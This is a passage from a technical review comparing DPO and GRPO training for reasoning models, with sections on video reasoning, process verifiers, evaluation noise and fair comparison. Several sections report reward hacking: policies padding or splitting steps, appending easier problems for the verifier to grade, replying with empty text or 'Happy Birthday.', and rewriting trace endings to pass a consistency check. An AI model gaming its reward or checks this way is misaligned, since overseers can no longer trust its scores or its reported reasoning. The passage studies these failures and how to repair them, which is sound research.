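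Choosing the longest qualifying trace probably added some length that did not improve accuracy. Traces were 19% longer after the third DPO round than after the second, but mean consistent accuracy was 0.1 points lower. Similarly, after the first DPO round, the version of the loop trained on images and videos averaged 249 tokens per response on MMVU, compared with 201 for the version trained only on videos, and both had a consistent accuracy of 63.6%. A run that chose a random qualifying trace instead of the longest would show whether the choice added unhelpful length.

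Long traces carry a particular risk with video. In *When Thinking Drifts*, Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared direct answers with reasoned ones on ten sets of video questions. Reasoning first often made Qwen2.5-VL less accurate, especially on questions that require only a quick look, such as whether the scene changes. They suggest that as a trace grows, the model attends more to its own text and less to the video. In their simple model of reasoning, each step is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so a chain of $T$ steps contains no error with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. If $\varepsilon$ is 2%, this probability is 90% for five steps and 67% for twenty. The simple model assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, but VerIPO's reflective pairs are meant to teach correction.

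In the later *Video-FLAIR*, Kulkarni and Fazli (2026) train a model to choose between answering directly, reasoning briefly and weighing alternatives at length. Its responses averaged 95 tokens, compared with 417 for models that always reason, and its accuracy on Video-MMMU was 4.8 points above that of the Qwen2.5-VL base model. VerIPO's best result on that set was 3.6 points above direct answering by its own base model, with 382 tokens per response. The evaluation conditions differed, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but long traces were evidently not necessary to improve accuracy.

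### When the training check is also the test

The consistency check and the inconsistency rate measure nearly the same thing, so a fall in that rate shows that DPO taught the model to satisfy the check. The model can do this either by learning to give the answer that its reasoning supports, or by keeping its answer and ending the trace with a sentence containing that answer.

The second way is easy to learn, because the prompt in Li and colleagues' experiments shows an example trace that ends with "so the answer is B", followed by the answer B. In the train example, the policy could add up the minutes wrongly, reach 16:15, write "so the answer is 16:25" and then answer 16:25. Qwen3-8B might well extract 16:25 from the trace and pass it.

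The accuracy figures don't show whether the model began to follow its traces or to adjust their endings to fit its answers. After the first GRPO round, 5.9% of MMVU responses had a right answer that contradicted the trace, and 7.4% had a wrong answer that did. If the model had begun to follow its traces, the first group would have turned wrong and some of the second group would have turned right, so the two effects could have cancelled. If it had begun to adjust the endings, accuracy would also have stayed level. Comparing the answers to individual questions before and after DPO would help to separate these explanations, as would ACRE's test with shuffled options.

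A consistent trace can still describe things that aren't in the video. Luo and colleagues found that many traces leading to wrong answers were logically flawless but relied on invented visual details or on an isolated moment of the clip. Qwen3-8B receives the question and the trace without the video, so it can't detect either problem. To address them, Luo and colleagues add a GRPO bonus for correct responses whose traces a language model judges to refer to the visual evidence. This raised accuracy by an average of 4 points over ten sets of questions, so checking a trace against the video may improve accuracy, which checking it against the answer did not do in VerIPO.

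### How firm the numbers are

Li and colleagues evaluated their models with almost no randomness in sampling, but they report no repeated training runs with different seeds. The drop in inconsistency from 13.3% to 2.2% is large and appears on several test sets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy changes of a point or less could easily be due to chance, given the variation between seeds in *Why2Speak*.

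Test conditions also shift scores by more than most of the differences between stages. The untrained model, prompted to reason, scored between 57.9% and 63.0% on MMVU depending on the number and resolution of video frames. Li and colleagues used the best of these settings throughout, so their own stages remain comparable, but comparisons with other papers are less reliable. *Meta-Video* (2026), which retested several video models under standard conditions, got 68.96% on MMVU from the same base model with a reasoning prompt. This is higher than any stage of VerIPO with reasoning activation and any of the specially trained reasoning models that *Meta-Video* tested, which did not include VerIPO.

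No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. Anyone could partly check it without training a model, by downloading the trained 7-billion-parameter model from Uni-MoE's *VerIPO* page and having a different judge, or a person, read its traces.

### Only partly reward-free

The DPO update in VerIPO uses no numerical reward, but the rest of the loop depends on one. GRPO trains on accuracy and format scores in every round. The average accuracy of a question's rollouts, scored by the same rule GRPO uses, then determines how the question is handled. A question that averages 0 goes to Gemini, one that averages up to 0.25 can yield reflective pairs, and one that averages 1 is usually dropped. The experiment therefore tests preference training as a supplement to outcome reward and provides little evidence on whether it could replace outcome reward.

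The later GRPO rounds may not have been necessary. Mean consistent accuracy fell slightly in both. The rounds did supply fresh rollouts for the next set of pairs, and accuracy on TOMATO rose by a point in the second. But sampling from the model without updating it, as Pang and colleagues did between their rounds of DPO, would also supply fresh rollouts and take less compute. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches for VerIPO.

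### Later work on video

The same team reused the recipe in *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (Li, Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a model for text, images, video and sound, but replaced GRPO with GSPO. A language model picked rollouts with logical reasoning and correct answers as positive examples, and Gemini-2.5-Flash again wrote traces for questions that the model in training always failed.

| Stage | MathVista | MathVerse | LogicVista | MMMU | Average |
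|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 58.9 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 47.1 | 40.2 |
| DPO after GSPO | 63.9 | 23.0 | 34.8 | 45.8 | 41.9 |

This time DPO raised accuracy by 5 percentage points on MathVista and 1.6 on average, though accuracy fell on MMMU. The four tests use images, and the results include no inconsistency rates, so they don't replicate VerIPO's main finding. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* attributes the gain to a small amount of data annotated by powerful commercial models. If that is right, the gain came more from those models' annotations than from the preference loss.

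Other researchers have mostly put the judgement into the reward. *Watching Itself Watch* (2026) describes several leading video reasoning models as GRPO with extra rewards. *Video-R2* (2025) rewards accurate references to moments in the video but filters out logically inconsistent traces. Among the reasoning models it compared, its own had the best agreement between trace and answer on 8 of 11 test sets. *VIDEOP2R* (2026) rewards perception and reasoning separately. Kulkarni and Fazli use DPO to train the verifier, while the policy learns from a numerical reward. Every 100 steps, they pair the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts and train the verifier on the pairs so that it keeps pace with the policy.

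The most careful comparison with outcome-only training comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VideoVera*. They generate questions from existing annotations of videos, such as object positions, camera paths and the times of actions. A program computes both the right answer and the steps that lead to it, so checking a trace requires no language model. If the reference has $M$ steps, the response has $N$, and $K$ of them match in the right order, the process reward is

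$$R_p=\frac{2K}{N+M}$$

A five-step response earns 0.67 when three of its steps match a four-step reference in order. Ma and colleagues add this score to rewards for the answer, the format and a fully correct response, and train with GRPO. The outcome-only version starts from the same model and uses the same data.

Outcome-only training raised the share of responses with a right answer and an entirely correct trace from the base model's 9.3% to 22.2%, though this training included a short period of imitating reference traces. Process rewards raised the share only to 22.9%, while accuracy rose from 52.3% to 55.8%. On the 434 questions that both versions answered correctly, process rewards corrected 24 faulty traces and introduced errors into 3 sound ones. The traces are short lists of steps in a fixed form, so answers have less room to diverge from the reasoning than they would in free prose.

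Process rewards also hurt performance outside the training tasks. On TOMATO, the version with process rewards scored 35.8%, compared with 38.5% for the outcome-only version. It answered 17 of 79 questions about gestures correctly, while the outcome-only version answered 33, often because it split one movement into several, such as describing a movement to the left as "right, then left". When Ma and colleagues swapped each video for another from the same task, the share of fully correct responses fell only from 22.9% to 13.8%. A model can evidently often guess both the answer and the steps without seeing the right video, and even an exact check of every step can't detect such guesses.

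## Direct comparisons of preference training and reward training

VerIPO's control compared a round of DPO with another round of GRPO, but the DPO round also had a process verifier and traces from a stronger model. To find out whether preference training itself is better or steadier, researchers have to give both methods the same starting model and resources. In the closest comparison to this, DPO and GRPO reached about the same accuracy once both trained on fresh samples. There is much less evidence on stability, because few teams repeat their training runs.

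### PPO's early lead over DPO

In 2024, the usual question was whether DPO could replace PPO. Xu and colleagues proved that DPO is exposed to the same flawed preferences as PPO. They also tested the two methods on dialogue and code generation, and PPO performed better in every comparison.

They explain DPO's weakness with an example of three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The data contain a single pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

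$$\mathcal{L}=\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b=0$. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always writes the first. PPO can't learn the mixed policy, because its KL penalty rules out any response that the reference model never writes. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

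This resembles likelihood displacement, and fresh samples should help with both problems by exposing the drift. Xu and colleagues found that DPO improved when they reduced the mismatch between the preference data and the model's own outputs. Part of PPO's lead may therefore have come from its fresh data rather than its use of a reward.

### Fixed and fresh pairs

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the preference pairs were renewed. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated responses and a second copy was trained on them. Every $s$ updates, the first copy received the second's current weights. Training is fully online when $s=1$, and the pairs stay fixed when $s$ is infinite. The researchers ran GRPO only with $s=1$, and they left out the division by response length that biases the usual version.

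Both methods used the same answer checker on mathematics problems. For DPO, the researchers randomly picked a correct response as the preferred one and an incorrect response as the rejected one. They left out multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer without useful reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
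| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, writer renewed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, writer renewed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, writer renewed every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Renewing the writer added 3.5 to 5.2 points on MATH-500. Switching from online DPO to GRPO changed every score by less than a point, which is below the standard error on MATH-500 and AMC, as one would expect given the formal similarity of the two updates. Renewing the writer every 100 updates was enough, which saves time because the writer can produce large batches in parallel without waiting for the learner.

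The methods differed more on open-ended instructions, where a learned reward model scored the responses. With GPT-4 as judge, online DPO won 83.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, GRPO won 75.2%, and DPO with fixed pairs won 53.2%. GRPO led online DPO by 54.3 to 50.4 on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge, so neither loss was consistently better.

The standard errors come from sampling 50 answers per problem, not from repeated training, so the experiment can't show which method varies less between seeds. Lanchantin and colleagues give several recommendations for keeping DPO stable when the model generating the answers changes during training, so DPO's reputation for stability evidently doesn't carry over automatically to newly generated pairs. Because the pairs were chosen by final answer alone, the experiment compares the two losses but doesn't test a process verifier.

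### Iterative DPO at a lower cost

If the two losses perform alike, the amount of computing each needs is a good basis for choosing between them. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DPO in several rounds, generating new responses for each round and labelling them with an answer checker. They report accuracy similar to that of reinforcement learning with much less computing.

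DPO-VP, a 7-billion-parameter model, averages 46.9% on a set of mathematics tests including AIME and AMC. SimpleRL-Zero, which another team trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, averages 45.7%. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) lists both figures alongside results for its own iterative DPO model, whose average rose from 42.1% after one round to 46.2% after two and 47.8% after three. Its training used 8,000 preference pairs and took two days on a single A100 GPU.

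These results show that a small team with modest hardware can match the accuracy of an early reinforcement-learning model. They are weaker evidence about how the losses compare, because the finished models come from different teams, whose training recipes differ in much more than the loss.

### A trial across four model sizes

Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, ran both kinds of training themselves on Qwen2.5-Instruct models of four sizes. They tested each model on 200 questions from GSM8K. The table gives accuracy when the model always picks its most probable next token.

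| Parameters | DPO (%) | GRPO (%) | Leader's margin in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.5 | 25.0 | DPO, 13 |
| 3 billion | 16.5 | 5.5 | DPO, 22 |
| 7 billion | 43.5 | 72.0 | GRPO, 57 |
| 14 billion | 74.0 | 75.5 | GRPO, 3 |

The margins at 3 and 7 billion parameters are too wide to be explained by the choice of test questions. The other two margins could be due to chance.

The difference in training data favours GRPO. The DPO model was trained on about 1,200 ready-made pairs, in three passes. The GRPO model made one pass over a similar number of questions, but it generated four new responses to each and received four rewards covering the format, the answer and the numbers in the trace. The trial therefore compares fixed data with newly generated data as much as it compares DPO with GRPO.

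Mohammadi and colleagues used the same learning rate and adapter settings in all eight runs to make the comparison fair, but settings that suit one loss function or model size can be wrong for another. They attribute the drop in performance at 3 billion parameters to these shared settings, since a larger model from the same family should not do worse than a smaller one.

The results also lack scores for the untrained models, and scores reported elsewhere raise doubts about both methods. *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, an undated paper from Amazon's research site, reports 84.9% on GSM8K for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, and Tu and colleagues report 92.4%. Both figures are well above the 72.0% the model scored after GRPO. Training may have damaged the model, or the test conditions (compressed weights and a strict response format) may have lowered its score. Either way, the conclusion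 that DPO gives "steadier improvements" has little support, because these scores don't show whether the model improved.

GRPO's advantage in what the paper calls faithfulness is also hard to interpret. At 14 billion parameters, a judge model rated GRPO's reasoning 0.748 out of 1 and DPO's 0.576, although their accuracy was nearly equal. A second model, used to test whether the reasoning entails a reference explanation, scored them 0.491 and 0.314. The first score measures the quality of the reasoning, and the second measures its agreement with the reference. Neither measures whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, or how often the reasoning contradicts that answer.

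### How large a gain must be

The same model's reasoning scores vary considerably between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed for sampling. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the most variation on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. AIME 2024 has 30 questions and AMC 2023 has 40, so one question is worth 3.3 points on the first and 2.5 on the second.

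Scores also depend on other evaluation settings. Changing the sampling temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, shifted them by up to 8. The same model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Switching the evaluation software lowered one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7% but left another's unchanged at 26.6%.

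A simple formula turns these figures into a threshold. If repeated tests of a model have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each of two models takes the test $n$ times, the difference between their averages exceeds the usual 95% margin when it is larger than

$$\Delta=1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

The table applies this to rounded standard deviations typical of the standardised results that Hochlehnert and colleagues publish.

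| Test | Standard deviation | Gain needed with one test run each | Gain needed with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5 | 13.9 | 4.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 4 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

On AIME, then, a single run of each model is evidence that one is better only if their scores differ by about 14 points, or four questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. Five may be too few, since *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Microsoft models, warns that two separate sets of five runs on AIME can lead to different conclusions.

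Averaging over several tests reduces the noise only somewhat. Given the deviations that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for a similar reinforcement-learning model, an average of AIME, AMC, MATH-500 and two other tests has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Two such averages from single runs would have to differ by 4 points to be distinguishable from noise, and DPO-VP leads SimpleRL-Zero by 1.2 points.

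Many published gains disappear under this standard. The Open-RS models, trained with reinforcement learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the reinforcement-learning models from that starting point, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across tests. Gains were more reliable when training started from a base model. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500. Imitating traces from larger models gave more reliable gains than reinforcement learning did, which is a reason to include imitation in any comparison of DPO with GRPO.

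All these thresholds concern repeated tests of one trained model. Training again with a new seed adds a second source of variation, with its own standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and the threshold for one trained model per method becomes

$$\Delta=1.96\sqrt{2\left(\sigma_T^2+\sigma^2/n\right)}$$

If $\sigma_T$ were 2 points, the threshold would stay above 5.5 points no matter how often the researchers repeated the test, unless they also did more training runs.

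The choice of problems also adds uncertainty. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a new method beats GRPO by 6.0 points over five mathematics tests, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.6 from resampling the problems. The same experiment includes GRPO-CARE, the consistency bonus that helped on video questions. GRPO-CARE scored half a point higher than GRPO on single answers but 1.1 points lower when one correct answer out of four was enough, so its benefit for accuracy in mathematics is doubtful.

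### Ranking traces within the answer check

Some methods borrow the ranking from preference training and keep GRPO's update. In G3PO, Pronesti and colleagues sort the rollouts for a question first by whether the answer is right and then by a process reward model's score. The advantage depends only on the resulting rank $\rho_i$, with 1 for the best:

$$A_i=2-\frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}$$

Tied rollouts each get the average of their ranks. Suppose the process reward model scores the three sound train rollouts equally, the contradictory one below them, and the one with the slip above the three that compute 16:15. The sound rollouts then get +1.43, the contradictory one +0.29, the one with the slip −0.29, and the three that compute 16:15 get −1.43. Training still makes the contradictory rollout more probable, but much less so than the sound ones, and it makes the rollout whose correct sum ends in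 a slip only slightly less probable.

The ranking has its largest effect when every answer is right, because outcome-only GRPO would provide no training signal in that case. If six sound traces tied and two contradictory ones tied below them, the sound traces would get +0.57 each and the contradictory ones −1.71 each. But real scores rarely tie, so eight equally good traces with trivially different scores would be spread from +2 to −2, and the update would reinforce whatever the process reward model happens to score higher.

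Pronesti and colleagues compared several ways of using the same two signals on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They averaged results over seven mathematics tests, sampling 32 answers per question.

| Method | Signals | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | answer only | 37.4 |
| GOPO (ranks) | process score only | 37.1 |
| GRPO | equal weights | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 80% answer, 20% process score | 39.5 |
| GDPO (each signal normalised separately) | both | 37.6 |
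| G3PO | answer first, then process score | 42.1 |

They conclude that the gain comes from giving the answer strict priority, but their baseline had the same priority and still finished 2.6 points behind. It put an 80% weight on the answer, which places every right answer above every wrong one when process scores lie between 0 and 1. The more likely cause is the even spacing of the ranks, which gives differences in reasoning more influence than a 20% weight does. Ranks alone don't help, since ranking by the answer alone gave 36.0%. The mathematics results come from a single training seed, so some of the 2.6 points may be due to chance.

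G3PO also scored higher than outcome-only GRPO in medical reasoning (65.2% against 62.7%) and in judging the risk of bias in clinical trials (59.5% against 57.7%). Its updates were more even in size, never exceeding twice their median, while GRPO's exceeded twice their median on 7% of steps and once reached nearly five times the median. This is direct evidence that optimisation was steadier within a run, but it does not show that results vary less between runs.

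The strict ranking makes the answer checker's errors more harmful. If the checker wrongly rejects a right answer, G3PO ranks that answer below every accepted one, however good its reasoning is. A weighted sum would let the process score offset part of the error.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

The starting model and the prompts are the easiest things to match in a comparison. *SRPO* (2026) starts every method from the same checkpoint, with the same prompt template, sampling temperature, rollouts per prompt and learning schedule, and averages results over five seeds. Under these conditions, GRPO reached 68.0% on AIME 2024 and PPO reached 55.3%. Because two kinds of reward training can differ this much, a comparison of DPO with PPO can't show how DPO compares with GRPO.

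*Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat* applies DPO to answers that a stronger model has corrected and concludes that the method can rival reinforcement learning, but its main results don't include a reinforcement-learning run from the same model and data. The corrections also provide knowledge that an answer checker doesn't.

A fair comparison gives each method the same sampling budget. *iGRPO* (2026) has the model write drafts and then refine them, so it compares eight drafts plus eight refinements with 16 rollouts for ordinary GRPO. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) adds DPO baselines with only two or four samples per question to match the budget of its own method. Methods with equal numbers of rollouts can still generate different numbers of tokens, particularly when one lengthens its traces. DPO also typically learns from only two of the responses it samples, while GRPO learns from all of them, so with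 equal sampling DPO has less to learn from and its update takes less compute.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) compares methods at equal total computation and again at an equal number of updates. It also gives ordinary GRPO the same computation budget by using larger groups. The larger groups produce only a small part of the new method's gain, so extra computation doesn't explain the rest.

A fair comparison should count verifier calls in the compute budget. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method at four and eight rollouts with a baseline at eight and 16. But a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scores the rollouts of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, so halving the rollouts may not halve the compute. Both methods should also use the same verifier. If DPO learns from a process verifier and GRPO only from an answer checker,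 the result reflects the difference in verifiers as well as the difference in losses.

Tuning is the hardest factor to equalise, because using the same settings for both methods does not mean that both have been tuned with equal effort. Ordinary DPO gave opposite results on MetaMath-Mistral-7B with different learning rates and values of $\beta$, which suggests how much can depend on tuning. A fair trial would test the same number of settings for each method on separate validation questions, then retrain each method at its best setting with several new seeds.

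An experiment could separate the effects of the loss and the verifier by training with DPO and GRPO, each with an answer checker and with a process verifier, always on fresh samples. PRO-Step varied the loss and the verifier but had no GRPO run, and Lanchantin and colleagues compared the losses using only an answer checker. The evaluation should include consistent accuracy, judged by a verifier not used in training. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across training seeds, each of the four combinations would need at least four runs for a 3-point difference to exceed the 95% margin of error.

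## Failures and repairs when a process verifier supplies the reward

A developer with a process verifier can add its scores to the reward and keep training with GRPO, which is simpler than building preference pairs. The policy then gets credit for its steps as well as its answer. Training often starts well, but over hundreds of updates the policy can learn to produce text that scores highly without solving the problem. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the measured reward rises but the model gets no better at what the designers wanted. Some developers of large models avoid process rewards partly for this reason.

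### What summing step scores teaches

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, then used its scores as rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward model beat the best published score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, so a weak verifier doesn't explain the results of that training.

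Reinforcement learning normally credits a reasoning step with its *return*, the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. The verifier scored steps that planned or restated the problem higher than steps that computed, so the policy learned to write the planning steps and leave out the solution. Two runs with summed scores collapsed at training step 25, although one of them also had ground-truth answers for a tenth of its questions. By training step 80 they averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model.

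The repair, called PURE, judges a trace by its worst step instead of its total. The table applies both rules to some invented scores.

| Trace | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good steps, then a wrong one | 0.5, 0.5, −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Two modest steps | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The first trace, padded with two more good steps | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.6 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| The first trace, stopped before the error | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

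When the reward is the sum of the step scores, the first two traces tie, and the padded version of the faulty one scores highest of the four. Using the minimum step score instead puts the faulty trace below the other, and padding doesn't raise its score. Stopping before the hard part is still rewarded under either rule, so using the minimum removes only the incentive to pad.

Cheng and colleagues implement the minimum by reweighting the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone:

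$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

With their setting of $T=0.1$, the wrong step in the first trace gets nearly all the weight, and the new scores add up to almost exactly −0.6. Every step up to and including the wrong one then has a return of about −0.6, and any later steps would have a return near zero.

With this change, process rewards alone brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 49.3%, against 48.3% for outcome-only training, and matched the accuracy of outcome-only training on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. At training step 270, however, the process reward climbed while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. This happened in every run that used only process rewards. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the design of their process reward model, which scores each step from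 the text before it and so can't detect that no solution follows. The minimum may also have contributed, since adding a step can lower it but never raise it, which favors responses with almost no steps.

Adding true answers for 10% of the questions prevented this failure and gave the best average score, 53.3%. Most of the 5-point lead over outcome-only training comes from AMC 2023, where the model trained with this combination answered 9 more of the 40 questions correctly. Without that test, the averages are 46.0% for the combination and 45.3% for outcome-only training. The combination also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other models, so it probably helps somewhat. However, all the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline.

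Training with mixed rewards can also collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a run on Qwen2.5-7B, still using the minimum, rewards and accuracy crashed at training step 365. The first long, highly repetitive responses with correct answers had appeared four steps earlier. The answer checker passed them, and the process reward model's training data contained no such repetition. Using a detector to withhold reward from these responses didn't help much, because the policy produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

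### Verifiers that write out their judgement

A verifier that reads the whole response before evaluating it should at least detect an empty one. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained such a verifier with 14 billion parameters. To produce the labels, a larger model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. This worked slightly better than giving the larger model the correct answer, which led it to accept flawed steps in solutions that reached that answer.

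The main reward was the verifier's final verdict on the solution, 1 or 0. Without format rules, this reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME dropped to near zero. The policy attempted the problem, then appended an unrelated one that it could already solve, and the verifier graded the second problem. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by requiring one answer, one boxed result and no text after the answer.

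Rewarding individual steps created other loopholes. One variant rewarded the share of steps judged correct. A trace with three correct steps and one wrong step scores 3/4, but splitting each correct step into three raises the score to 9/10 without fixing the error. The policy learned to split steps this way, and a problem it had solved in 19 steps at training step 80 took 39 by training step 270. Another variant divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put entire solutions into a single step.

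With the format rules in place, rewards from the version of the verifier that explains each judgement produced a better 7-billion-parameter policy than rewards based on true answers, averaging 47.4% against 43.9% on six mathematics tests. The averages were 45.2% and 41.4% over 16 sampled answers per question, a less noisy measure. This is the strongest result here for a process verifier as a reward, though the verifier was twice the size of the policy, which may have gained some knowledge from it. Checking steps was apparently not enough by itself, since the policy trained with a version that labels steps without explaining them averaged 40.3% on the same measure, below the policy trained on true answers.

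### Phasing the process reward out

The hacked policies so far wrote mathematics, where a nonsensical reply is easy to spot. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found a version that looks more like diligence. Their policy, Qwen3.5-9B, edits film trailers by calling tools over dozens of turns. The tasks are choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. One Gemini model judges every turn, and programs and a second Gemini model score the finished edit. The advantage of turn $t$ in rollout $i$ is

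$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\mathrm{out}}+w\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $A_i^{\mathrm{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage, $r_{i,t}$ is the judge's score, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at that turn across the group. The weight $w$ was 0.5.

After update 30 of 50, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The judge had scored inspecting the footage and reflecting on it highly, and the policy did so much of both that it often used up its budget before delivering an edit. In a second run, the weight on the process reward stayed at 0.5 until update 20, fell to zero by update 30 and stayed there.

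| Training | Sound and transitions | All tasks | Tool calls per rollout | Rollouts cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3 |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1 |
| Process reward, phased out | 0.293 | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2 |

Phasing out the process reward made the method score higher than outcome-only training instead of lower. Nearly all of the gain is on the sound and transitions task, the longest of the four, which took the untrained model 87 turns on average. On the other three tasks, the phased method averaged 0.568 and outcome-only training averaged 0.559. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long rollouts mix more good and bad turns, so giving every turn the same credit wastes more information in long rollouts.

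They chose the schedule after watching the first run go wrong, and a developer without a trustworthy outcome score wouldn't know when to stop. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that was learning to write critiques. The process reward rose and the outcome reward fell as the model repeated identical critiques.

### PROF: process scores as a filter

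Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, keep the process scores out of the reward. Their method, PROF, samples more rollouts than it needs and uses the scores only to decide which ones GRPO trains on. A rollout with $H_i$ steps, scored $r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,H_i}$, gets a consistency score

$$c_i=o_i\left[\frac{1}{H_i}\sum_{h=1}^{H_i} r_{i,h}-\kappa\,\mathbf 1\big(H_i=1\ \text{or}\ H_i\ge H_{\max}\big)\right]$$

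where $o_i$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The $\kappa$ term penalises traces with a single step or with very many, the shapes that policies drifted into under ScalePRM's step rewards. PROF then ranks right and wrong answers separately and keeps a balanced number of each. It prefers right answers with well-scored steps. Among the wrong answers, one version keeps a random selection and another keeps those with badly scored steps.

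Suppose PROF keeps four of the eight train rollouts. With an accurate verifier, the two correct rollouts it keeps both have sound reasoning, and it drops the contradictory one. Under the second version, it also drops the rollout with the slip, because that rollout's sum is correct. GRPO then makes the two sound traces more likely and two that compute 16:15 less likely, and it doesn't train on the two rollouts whose reasoning and answer disagree. A high process score can never make GRPO reinforce a wrong answer.

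To compare filtering with rewarding, Ye and colleagues also ran GRPO with the average step score added to the reward. The table shows mean accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests.

| Starting model | GRPO | Scores added to the reward | PROF, filtering right answers | PROF, filtering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
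| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The same process reward model did harm when used as a reward but mostly helped when used as a filter. As a reward, it led the policy to write long, repetitive steps, and the policy's entropy collapsed towards zero. Filtering at random improved only slightly on GRPO, so some of the filter's benefit comes from the process reward model's scores. PROF needs extra compute to sample and score more rollouts, but it still led by almost 2 points when estimated compute was equal. It did worse only on Llama, perhaps because the process reward model was trained on text from Qwen models and misjudged Llama's wrong answers.

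The evidence on reasoning quality is more modest. Claude, acting as judge, found flawed reasoning in 26% of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that discarding half at random would remove. About 18% of the remaining answers were still flawed. After training, Claude found flaws in 8% of GRPO's correct test answers and 6% of PROF's. If the test answers are comparable with the earlier ones, outcome reward produced most of the improvement without a filter, much as Wen and colleagues would predict.

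PROF also does nothing for a group in which every answer is right, which is where a process verifier has the most to add.

### VeriGate: step scores when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) addresses the opposite case. It uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and switches to step scores when all the answers are wrong. A step's return is again the sum of the scores from that step onwards. To get the step's advantage, the method subtracts the average return over all steps in the group and divides the result by the standard deviation.

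The first two traces in the PURE example have scores of (0.5, 0.5, −0.6) and (0.2, 0.2). If both end in wrong answers and make up the whole group, the returns are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.6 for the first trace and 0.4 and 0.2 for the second. The advantages are +0.90, −0.42 and −1.75 for the first and +0.90 and +0.37 for the second. The update therefore reinforces the opening of the first trace and discourages its error, and it reinforces all of the second trace.

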